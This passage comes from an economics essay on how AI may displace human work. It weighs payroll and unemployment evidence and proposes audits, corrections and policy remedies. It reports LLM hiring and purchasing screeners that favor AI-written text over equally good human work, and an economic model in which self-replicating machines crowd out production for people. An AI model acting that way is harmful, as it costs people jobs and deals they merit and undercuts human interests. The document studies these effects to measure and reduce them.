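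With only two people, money that one spends with the other also comes straight back. Someone who bought from a neighbor in a city of millions couldn't count on that, and would have more reason to take a better offer from an AI. So people might buy from AI sellers even if avoiding them would keep more money among people.

Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines tend to multiply faster than others, and they take over if the market can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work as intended. In every stable outcome, AI produces only more AI, and people have nothing left to consume.

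## Do job and market records show which mechanism is at work?

If people were already losing a lot of work to AI, through bias or replacement, employment and income records should show it. American records show young people losing ground in jobs that AI can do. The pattern fits replacement better than bias, but economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

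The strongest evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of ADP's clients from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work an LLM could take over. Exposure is fairly high for bank tellers and receptionists and low for nursing aides.

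Total employment shows little sign of replacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the most exposed group.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed jobs about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

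The shortfall was 15 percent by the same measure in July 2025, so it has grown since. An earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported a relative decline of 16 percent, but it used a different calculation that adjusted for shocks to particular firms.

The gap comes from hiring rates, which diverged between the most and least exposed occupations. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

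Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separates uses that automate a task from uses that help a person do it. Where automating uses were one standard deviation more common, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Uses that help a person were not associated with slower growth for this age group, and were associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their forties.

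This finding points most clearly to labor substitution, because biased screening software would affect any occupation whose employers use it, whether or not AI can do the work. The absence of a gap among older workers is weaker evidence, because most of them already have jobs and don't face screening. Fewer openings and harsher screening would both affect new entrants first.

### Other explanations for the gap

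Occupations more exposed to AI employ far more graduates than other occupations do. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 points to 9 and was only borderline significant. If AI is especially good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, and 18 is closer to the truth. The lower figure is closer if the pandemic damaged graduates' education, or if demand for them weakened for some other reason unrelated to AI.

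In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work rather than AI. The payroll data also show an early decline. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, which were over by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 points came afterward, and a return to normal would not explain them.

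Remote work could have a more lasting effect, because managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet. According to OPB, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do remotely. It also found that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Federal Reserve researchers quoted by The Daily Upside compared younger and older workers with the same AI exposure and still found a gap.

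Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for remote work reduced their gap only from 18 points to 15, and that the gap also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home. They acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. The results probably differ because the studies used different data, and nobody has settled which data set is more reliable for this question.

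Higher interest rates are a less likely cause. They hurt occupations such as construction most, and those tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for interest rates left the gap unchanged.

ADP's clients also may not represent the country well, since they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ most for education, health and public administration. The payroll figures are therefore more believable for office industries than for the whole economy.

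### Why unemployment hasn't jumped

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in unemployment data and didn't find it. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

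The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3 percent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Fairlie and Wu also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

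Other unemployment figures give little support to the idea that AI is putting people out of work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calculates that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports rising unemployment among young people both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. But AI could still be the cause, because graduates who can't get office jobs may take jobs that non-graduates would otherwise have had, which would raise unemployment in both groups.

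The payroll and unemployment results can both be right. As TechSpot points out, companies can cut entry-level hiring without raising unemployment if young people find jobs elsewhere or stop looking.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the affected young workers did not become unemployed. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57 percent of the young workers in the payroll sample, so a 19 percent shortfall there amounts to about 11 percent of all the jobs the age group would have had. If everyone affected had become unemployed, and the sample represented the country, youth unemployment would have risen by about 11 percentage points, but among graduates it rose by one point.

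So either most of these young people did something else, or the national shortfall is much smaller than the one at ADP's clients. The measure also exaggerates the loss when people choose a different occupation. If a school leaver becomes a nursing aide instead of a receptionist, the count falls in exposed jobs and rises in the others. Both changes widen the gap, although nobody is out of work.

Fairlie and Wu's result doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same household survey very noisy for narrow age and occupation groups, so it could miss a moderate change.

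### Missing white-collar jobs

The payroll study covers young workers, but a November 2026 estimate covers white-collar workers of all ages. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the workforce group RAISE US compared white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million the trend implies.

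White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 missing jobs are growth since then that the earlier trend predicted but that didn't happen. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether that trend was still a good guide. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a huge pandemic hiring wave as possible causes besides AI. If firms hired several years' worth of staff in 2021 and 2022, some of the shortfall would have happened without AI.

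Weak overall demand for labor is a poor explanation, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell. The researchers also say that the missing workers "aren't being laid off," which is consistent with the payroll study's finding about hiring. But neither fact distinguishes AI from the other possible causes. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 would also stop hiring before it laid anyone off.

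### Labor's share of income

The official labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), Commerce Department data put pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which less than half of the country's income went to workers. The three-point gap between this figure and the Bureau's second-quarter figure doesn't measure a fall in the labor share, because the Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming, while the Commerce Department's covers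 the whole economy.

Restrepo's model predicts that labor's share of income will fall as compute takes over more work, but most of the US decline happened too early for AI to explain. The share began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve official Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows it mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Even at 57 percent, the share had already fallen by seven of the eleven points it has lost since 2000, long before ChatGPT.

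The latest drop is steeper, with the Bureau's figure falling from 53.7 to 52.8 percent in a single quarter. Corporate profits, by the figures Crosby cites, rose by 400.9 billion dollars that quarter, compared with 74.4 billion the quarter before. AI might have contributed, but the share would also fall if chip makers and data-center owners earned much larger profits and no worker lost a job. Phillips offers another explanation, that workers' bargaining position has weakened markedly over the last five years.

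The labor share of income falls when work goes to AI suppliers, whether because AI replaces human labor or because AI systems favor other AIs. So even if AI had caused the whole drop in the labor share, we couldn't tell from the drop which mechanism was at work.

### Fewer openings or harsher screening

The shortage of young workers in exposed jobs could be because employers want fewer beginners, or because they want as many as before but use AI screeners that reject more of them. In both cases, payroll records show fewer young people starting work.

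Hires equal openings multiplied by the fill rate, the share of openings that end in a hire. Suppose an employer used to advertise 100 junior jobs and fill 90, and now hires 72 people. It may have cut its openings to 80 and still fill 90 percent of them, or it may still advertise 100 and fill only 72 percent.

Data on entry-level openings conflict. In New York, entry-level postings fell by roughly 37 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026). Much of that decline happened when AI was far less capable than it is now. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of U.S. postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, and practically unchanged in the economy as a whole. But worldwide, the consulting firm PwC counted 11 million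 early-career postings in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018 (Fortune, 2026). That increase may partly reflect employers advertising more jobs online, and the count covers all occupations, so it doesn't rule out a decline in those exposed to AI.

Kelly Education cites figures from iCIMS, a maker of recruitment software, showing that in May, openings in the United States were 9 percent higher than a year earlier, hires were 1 percent higher, and applications were 11 percent lower. The fill rate, or hires per opening, therefore fell by about 7 percent, which could be a sign of stricter screening. But hires per application rose by about 13 percent, so the average applicant had a better chance of being hired. These figures come from one vendor and cover all kinds of jobs, but they suggest that a low fill rate alone is poor evidence that screeners have become stricter.

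Job openings are also becoming harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Wiles and Horton's finding that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. If writing a job ad takes a minute instead of an hour, a firm may advertise a position just to see who applies. The fill rate then falls even if screening is no stricter than before.

It would therefore help to know who gets the jobs. If there are fewer openings, employers will hire fewer beginners of every kind. If screeners favor AI-written text, applicants who used AI will get a larger share of the jobs at the expense of equally good applicants who didn't. This bias need not hurt young people, and it should help them if they use AI to write applications more than older applicants do.

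### Moving jobs and losing them

When every applicant is human, a biased screener mainly moves jobs from some people to others. Suppose a publisher has ten staff jobs for translators and a hundred equally good applicants, half of whom had an LLM rewrite their applications. An unbiased screener would choose five people from each half on average. A screener that favors AI-written text might choose seven who used an LLM and three who didn't. Two jobs would move from one group to the other, but the publisher would still employ ten people.

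Now suppose the publisher has ten contracts to award instead, and freelancers and AI companies make equally good offers at the same price. If the software's bias again turns an even split into seven contracts for AI companies and three for freelancers, human translators as a group lose two contracts. As long as employers fill their jobs, a biased choice lowers total human employment only where an AI can win the contract.

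The résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues is evidence about the first case. Even the large preferences they measured would not by themselves explain 1.5 million missing jobs, because employers would hire other people in place of the rejected applicants. The preferences could still seriously harm those applicants, especially if one employer after another rejects the same people.

Bias can also lower employment before anyone applies for a job. A firm may let software decide whether to hire a translator or buy AI translation. If the software overrates the AI option, the firm never advertises the job. The records will then show fewer openings, as they would if AI translation were the better deal. So data on openings and fill rates can show whether the loss happens before or during screening, but not whether the decision not to hire was biased.

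### What each mechanism predicts

Telling the mechanisms apart requires combining several kinds of evidence. The table describes the case where the other two mechanisms are absent and the total amount of work stays the same.

| What to check | AI replaces labor | AI buyers favor AI | People have unequal AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings for people | Fewer | Fewer where AI can supply the work; otherwise unchanged | Unchanged |
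| Price of human work | Falls toward the AI price | Falls by up to *b* if sellers can find the least biased buyers | Higher for people with good help, lower for others |
| Human win rate against AI when value, price and dealing cost are equal | About half | Below half | About half |
| Effect of AI help | Protects people if it makes their work better or cheaper | AI style alone wins deals, if style triggers the bias | Wins deals and better prices |
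| Markets where all buyers are human | Same losses | No loss from AI buyers' bias | Same gaps between people |

The row on equal offers describes the most direct test of bias, but none of the employment or income records contain the data for it. A payroll shows whom a firm hired and what it pays them, but not the offers it turned down.

The pay data don't clearly fit any of the three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, and starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relation to exposure. Replacement should eventually push pay down toward the price of AI, but employers rarely cut wages quickly. The researchers also suggest that AI may be taking over routine tasks in some jobs, which can raise pay, and expert tasks in others, which can lower it. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in high-income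 exposed occupations.

Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist them, which fits the view that good assistance protects workers. But this evidence is indirect. It compares occupations, so it can't show whether a translator with a good AI assistant does better than a translator with a bad one.

The comparison with human buyers is also missing. The payroll study comes closest by comparing states by how much their workforces use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by about 19 percent in the states that use it most, and by the least in the states where use is just emerging. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners. But firms in high-use states may also use AI more to screen applicants, so bias could produce the same result.

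### Auditing an AI screener

An audit could measure the bias directly. Researchers would collect real applications, have an LLM rewrite a random half without adding any facts, and send some of each kind to an AI screener and some to human screeners. Suppose these are the shares that each shortlists:

| Screener | Human-written | AI-rewritten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
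| Human | 24% | 26% | 2 points |

The human screeners also prefer the rewritten applications, by 2 points, perhaps because the rewrites are clearer. The AI screener prefers them by 8 points, so its excess preference is 6 points. Some of that excess could still be good judgment that people lack, which is also a limitation of the human baseline that Laurito and colleagues used.

The audit also separates the AI screener's bias from its strictness. If the AI and human screeners each read 1,000 applications, half of them rewritten, the AI shortlists 100 human-written and 140 rewritten ones, and the human screeners shortlist 120 and 130. Applicants who wrote their own applications therefore lose 20 places when the AI replaces the human screeners. Ten go to applicants with rewritten applications, and the other ten disappear because the AI shortlists 24 percent of all applicants, while the human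 screeners shortlist 25 percent.

Two thousand applications wouldn't be enough, however. With 500 in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 6-point excess is about plus or minus 7.5 points, so the excess could be due to chance. With 5,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2.4 points. Fewer applications would be needed if both kinds of screener read the same ones.

All the applicants in this audit are human, so it measures how many places the bias moves from some people to others. To measure work that people lose to AI, the audit would have to test purchasing software, with AI suppliers among the bidders. It could also vary the price to find *b*. Suppose a freelancer and an AI company offer equally good translations with the same delivery time for 60 dollars. If the software chooses the freelancer only 30 percent of the time at that price, but half the time when the freelancer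 lowers the price to 56 dollars, its bias is about 4 dollars.

Audits of live systems are harder to run than laboratory experiments. The résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues involved no real employer, and Aka's field experiments didn't test for a preference for AI-written text. Researchers can send matched applications to real employers, as Carlsson and Rooth did, but they can rarely tell from a rejection letter whether a person or a program made the decision. An employer or a software vendor could solve this by having both a person and a program screen a random sample of incoming applications.

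Existing employment records can't replace such an audit. ADP removes the names of its client firms from the data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't match hiring to each firm's use of AI. The household survey that Fairlie and Wu used covers people's work and job search, not how employers screened them. Job postings show what employers advertised, but not who applied or whether anyone got the job. Researchers would need records that follow each opening or contract from the decision to seek a person to the final choice. The records would have to include which offers an LLM wrote, whether software or a person compared them, and how often the work went to an AI supplier.

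## Which remedies work against which mechanism?

An employer whose audit turns up a bias toward AI-written text can correct its software. But when a translator loses work because AI can do it for 6 dollars, the software is right to pick the AI, and removing bias won't bring the work back. Helping that translator requires taxes, transfers, wider ownership of AI or a different kind of technology.

### Correcting the AI buyer

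Xu and colleagues tried two simple corrections on three of their résumé screeners. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé and to judge only the quality of the content. The other was a majority vote among the screener and two very small versions of Llama, which had shown little or no preference for their own text. The last column of the table shows the calculated result of replacing the two small models with coin tosses.

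| Screener | Gap before | With the instruction | With the majority vote | With two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

The Robert H. Smith School of Business, in *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), says these strategies cut the bias by more than half. The vote did, but the instruction to ignore the author did so only for Llama. GPT-4o and DeepSeek kept most of their preference, perhaps because it did not depend on identifying the author. If a screener simply rates AI prose as more convincing, that instruction changes little.

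The vote could reduce bias without leading to better choices of applicants. Suppose coin tosses replaced the two small models. Half the time the two coins would agree and settle the vote, and the other half they would cancel out and the screener would decide. This would halve the bias, but a screener that picks the better of two applicants 90 percent of the time on its own would see that rate fall to 70 percent. The small models reduced the bias more than coins would have, but Xu and colleagues report only the change in bias, not whether the panel chose better applicants. Some of the original preference was also reasonable, since the AI summaries in this test could include impressive facts that the applicants had left out.

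A panel of large models would probably judge better, but it would remove less of the bias, because all the large models in the experiment preferred AI text.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce bias by adjusting a model's activations, the long lists of numbers an LLM turns text into as it reads. They looked for a pattern in these numbers that separated biased votes from fair ones, then added a correction to the activations while the model was judging. Their judge, Llama 3.1-8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other LLMs decided by majority vote which summary was really better.

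Adding a reminder about the bias to the judge's prompt corrected none of the judge's undeserved votes for itself. The table shows the effects of fine-tuning (further training on examples) and two kinds of activation correction when the judge didn't know who had written what.

| Correction | Undeserved votes for itself reversed | Deserved votes for itself reversed | Deserved votes for the rival reversed |
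|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Activations, averaged from examples | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Activations, found by optimization | 97% | 47% | 50% |

A correction that removes more bias can still leave the judge making more mistakes. Suppose the judge votes for itself 100 times and deserves 60 of those votes, so it makes 40 mistakes. The averaged correction mostly makes the judge vote against itself, so it fixes 39 mistakes but reverses 52 good votes, leaving 53 mistakes. Fine-tuning fixes 20 mistakes and adds 7, leaving 27.

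These results come from one small model judging another model's work, so they may not carry over to choices between AI and human sellers. A firm that rents its LLM from another company usually can't change its activations, though the company that built the model could.

### Hiding the style

Another approach is to change the text instead of the judge. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing two words with synonyms made LLMs worse at recognizing their own answers. It also made them somewhat more accurate as judges when their own answer was the wrong one. In these cases, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy rose from 26.8 to 33.5 percent, and Kimi-K2's from 28.8 to 32.2 percent.

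Both models still got about two thirds of these questions wrong, possibly because the questions were hard. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their corrected baseline to an obfuscation experiment, two of the three judges showed no self-preference, and the third kept only 6 to 8 points of it. A firm should therefore check for bias before paying to remove it.

To remove a bias toward AI style, the publisher could have one LLM rewrite every offer in the same style before another LLM compares them. Replacing two words with synonyms won't make AI prose look human. Rewriting every offer would also be cheaper than the gate tax. Suppose 100 translators each send ten offers a month. If each translator needs a writing assistant that costs 20 dollars a month, together they pay 2,000 dollars a month. If the publisher rewrites all 1,000 offers at 5 cents each, it pays 50 dollars a month.

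Rewriting has its own risks. In the résumé experiment, Llama added claims to some summaries despite instructions not to. A rewrite also can't include a strength that the seller forgot to mention, and when a publisher is hiring a writer, it removes evidence of how well the candidates write. For most purchases, it would be safer to have every bidder fill in the same form, which could cover the price, the delivery date, past customers and a sample of the work. But if bidders must also state whether they are a person or an AI company, a buyer that reacts to identity can still be biased.

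### Audits and labels

Once an audit has measured the bias in dollars, it is easy to correct. If the publisher's software favors AI suppliers by 4 dollars, the publisher can add 4 dollars to every AI price before comparing offers. The figure applies only to that LLM and that kind of work, so the publisher would need a new audit whenever the software changed.

A human baseline can mislead if the people in the audit know which sellers are AI. In the group-bargaining experiment, people made lower offers to players labeled AI. If people choose the AI supplier in 40 percent of equal matchups and fair software chooses it in 50 percent, the audit would show a 10-point bias that the software doesn't have. Auditors can avoid this by hiding the sellers' identities from the human judges, or by checking later which work turned out better.

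The Smith School's article also reports the researchers' suggestions that employers should disclose that they use AI to screen résumés and that outside auditors should measure self-preference. Disclosure to applicants could backfire, because those who can afford a good LLM would use it to rewrite their résumés and those who can't would fall further behind. Disclosure to an auditor doesn't have this side effect.

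Labels can help or harm people, depending on what triggers the bias. If AI buyers mark down text labeled as AI-written, as LLMs did with literary passages, the label would offset the advantage of AI style, but it would also hurt a translator who had used an LLM to polish a pitch. Labeling the seller as human would help if the AI buyer favors human workers, but hurt if it rates AI as more reliable. Until researchers know which reaction is more common in real purchases, it seems safer to hide the seller's identity from the software when that identity has no bearing on the work.

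Labels also help against replacement, because some customers want human work and can't buy it if they can't identify it. Suppose an AI translation costs $6 and a small press would pay $50 for a human one. A translator who needs $40 can win that job only if the press can tell the difference. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) discusses "proof of personhood", a credential showing that a unique human controls an account. Some systems issue it after scanning a person's iris, and others after verified people vouch for the applicant. The credential would stop an AI company from posing as fifty freelancers, but a real freelancer could still sell unedited AI translations as human work.

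### What current law covers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to treat people worse because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The list doesn't include being human or writing without AI. Title VII also generally doesn't cover independent contractors, such as the freelance translator.

Applicants might have an indirect claim under the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a neutral-looking practice illegal if it harms a protected group more than others and the employer can't justify it. A preference for AI text could disadvantage a protected group if women used AI less than men, or if the LLM was actually marking down a dialect. But this route is narrowing at the federal level. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, a federal memo argued in June 2026 that enforcing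 disparate impact contradicts Title VII.

Mills also describes two lawsuits that could matter here. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether companies that sell screening software can face discrimination claims. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether AI scores of applicants fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights to see and dispute reports about them. The Act may be more useful against AI-favoring bias than discrimination law, because those rights don't depend on belonging to a protected group. But an applicant who saw a low score would still have to show that it contained an error, and marking down human-written prose may not count as one.

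New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is the best-known rule on hiring software. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the country and an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. The audits it requires compare how often the software selects people by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by whether they used AI.

A screener strongly biased toward AI-written résumés could pass an audit that compares selection rates for men and women. Suppose it selects 28 percent of applicants with AI-written résumés and 20 percent of equally good applicants who wrote their own. If men and women use AI equally often, it selects the same share of each, and the audit finds no disparity. If 70 percent of men and 30 percent of women use AI, it selects 25.6 percent of men and 22.4 percent of women. The women's rate is then 0.875 times the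 men's, still above the 0.8 that American regulators have traditionally used as a warning threshold.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect tougher enforcement from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is also working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing pressure on California employers that screen with AI, again over concerns about race. Stricter enforcement won't reveal a preference for AI text unless audits start to measure it. Auditors could do that by sending the software matched pairs of test résumés, without needing to know which applicants used AI.

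Competition law has rules against "self-preferencing", but there the term means a company favoring its own products. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to rank their own products above similar ones from rivals. It could apply if such a platform's shopping agent favored the platform's own AI services. It fits the bias in the experiments poorly, because LLMs mostly favored AI text in general, including text by competitors' models. For example, a publisher's software that favors an unrelated AI translation company isn't promoting its maker's products.

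None of these rules prevents an employer from replacing people because AI is cheaper, but some laws require employers to report doing so. Mills says that since October 2026, Connecticut employers that carry out mass layoffs have had to disclose in writing whether AI contributed. In the payroll data, though, young workers' losses came from reduced hiring, which layoff disclosures don't cover.

### Taxes and transfers

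Unlike bias, replacement produces a gain that others can share. Suppose the publisher used to pay the translator 60 dollars for work the translator would have done for 40. When AI does the same work for 6 dollars, the publisher saves 54 dollars and the translator loses the 20 dollars they earned above their minimum. The publisher could compensate the translator in full and still be 34 dollars ahead. A biased publisher that chooses a 60-dollar AI supplier over an equally good 56-dollar translator has no saving to share.

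Restrepo suggests two ways to share the gains from advanced AI. Governments could redistribute them through a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and pay its returns to everyone.

The first problem is what to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Suppose people earn wages of 10 out of a total income of 100, and later 10 out of 1,000. A 30 percent wage tax raises 3 both times, but that falls from 3 percent of total income to 0.3 percent. If people spend 700 of the 1,000 on consumption, a 10 percent consumption tax raises 70.

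Korinek and Lockwood therefore favor consumption taxes for a first stage, in which AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. Such a tax reaches owners of AI companies when they spend their profits, and it doesn't discourage investment. Combined with an equal payment to everyone, it also redistributes. If one person spends 20,000 dollars a year and another spends 500,000, a 10 percent tax collects 52,000. Paying each person 26,000 leaves the first 24,000 better off and the second 24,000 worse off. The limits are evasion, the cost of collecting the tax, and people's tendency to do more for themselves at home when prices rise.

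A tax on AI services can work the same way if it applies only to what consumers buy. Korinek and Lockwood include token taxes, which are taxes on the units of text that LLMs produce, in this category. Businesses would be exempt, so the tax wouldn't change the publisher's choice between the translator and the AI company.

Taxes on compute and robots do change that choice by making AI more expensive for firms. To save the job of a translator who needs 40 dollars, a tax would have to add 34 dollars to an AI price of 6. The publisher would then hire the translator, so the tax would raise nothing from that job. A smaller tax would raise money but leave the translator without work. Governments therefore can't count on the same tax both to protect a job and to pay for the transfer that would replace its wages. Korinek and Lockwood treat such taxes as a second choice in the first stage because the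 taxes discourage productive investment.

Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is more speculative. In this stage, AI systems own much of the economy and use a growing share of it for their own purposes, so there is less human consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing resource, where taking too much now leaves less to grow for later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If the capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, people take 4.8 and leave 115.2.

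The best rate depends on how willing people are to postpone consumption. With the same 20 percent growth but more reluctance to wait, it rises to about 11 percent, or 13.2 out of 120. Both figures assume that governments can still collect taxes from such systems, which may be the harder problem.

### Shared ownership

Ownership gives people a claim on AI's income without a new tax each year. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public wealth funds that hold shares in AI companies and "universal basic capital", which would give individuals their own shares. They also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits.

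They see ownership as a kind of insurance because it pays the most when wages have fallen furthest behind. Suppose a public fund owns a tenth of all compute and compute earns 90, so the fund receives 9. If compute's income grows to 990, the fund receives 99 without anyone having to predict the growth or pass a law in response. If AI stalls, the fund still receives 9.

The main difficulty is getting the shares. A government that buys them needs tax revenue now, and if investors already expect a boom, the price it pays will reflect that. A surprise tax that took some of the existing capital would be efficient in theory, since nobody could avoid it, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because owners would fear another. Windfall clauses cost the public nothing but are voluntary.

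Most of these remedies become harder with delay. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that past innovations in public finance, such as the welfare state and the value-added tax, responded to major economic shifts, sometimes late. Korinek and Lockwood would rather start early, with better consumption taxes and some public ownership while wages still pay for most things.

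Ownership and transfers can replace a translator's income and keep people in the economy as customers, but they don't give the translator any work. Restrepo argues that work has also shown people that others depend on them, and that this connection would break in an economy run on AGI. The economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but with AGI, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed."

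### Paying for human work

Governments could tie the payments to work instead, which Korinek and Lockwood mention as a subject of debate. Suppose the government pays part of the fee whenever a publisher hires a human translator. If AI charges 6 dollars and a translator needs 40, the translator can compete once the subsidy is a little over 34 dollars. If the publisher's software also has a 5-dollar bias toward AI, the subsidy has to be a little over 39. Such a subsidy is one of the few remedies that help people win back deals under both mechanisms, because a lower price offsets a disadvantage whatever its cause.

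It is also wasteful, because the translator gives up time worth 40 dollars to save compute worth 6. In research that Korinek and Lockwood cite, Korinek and Megan Juelfs find that tying payments to work makes sense only if work benefits people in ways they don't take into account themselves. If translators know how much they enjoy being useful, they will accept lower fees, and a cash payment with no work requirement leaves that choice to them.

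### Steering technology toward workers

Another way to protect workers is to influence which technologies companies develop. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. The article proposes lower taxes on labor, taxes on technology that only replaces workers, research grants that consider the effect on jobs, and a say for employees when firms choose new technology.

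Making human work more valuable can protect people from both replacement and a moderate bias. In the earlier example, the translator who checked a 6-dollar AI draft added 10 dollars of value, and so could charge up to 16 dollars against costs of 14. A 5-dollar bias toward AI suppliers lowers that maximum to 11 dollars, which no longer covers the translator's costs. If better tools raise the value of the checking to 20 dollars, the translator can charge up to 21 dollars even with the bias.

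The example also shows that bias can still matter when AI is very cheap. Removing the bias does nothing for a translator who works alone and needs 40 dollars, but it saves the job of one who uses AI and adds 10 dollars to the AI's work.

In the model in *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), steering helps more where the social safety net is inefficient, because compensating workers afterward is expensive for governments there. As technology devalues labor, the benefit of steering first rises and then falls, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. The aim of steering then shifts from making workers more productive to improving people's lives in other ways, such as making the goods they consume relatively cheaper, an example Korinek and Lockwood give. Korinek therefore sees steering mainly as a way to gain time to build other institutions.

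A practical objection is that the same technology often both helps workers and replaces them. An LLM that drafts translations for a translator to check can also produce them directly for the publisher. Whether it helps or replaces the translator depends on how much the checking still adds, and that changes with each new model. A grant committee would have to predict this years in advance.

### AI assistants for everyone

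If the main problem is that some people have better AI help than others, the obvious remedy is to give everyone good help. A public program could pay for a capable writing and negotiating assistant. It would cover the gate tax and protect people from the losses that users of the weaker agent suffered in Project Deal. If everyone had the same assistant, a preference for AI style would no longer give anyone an advantage.

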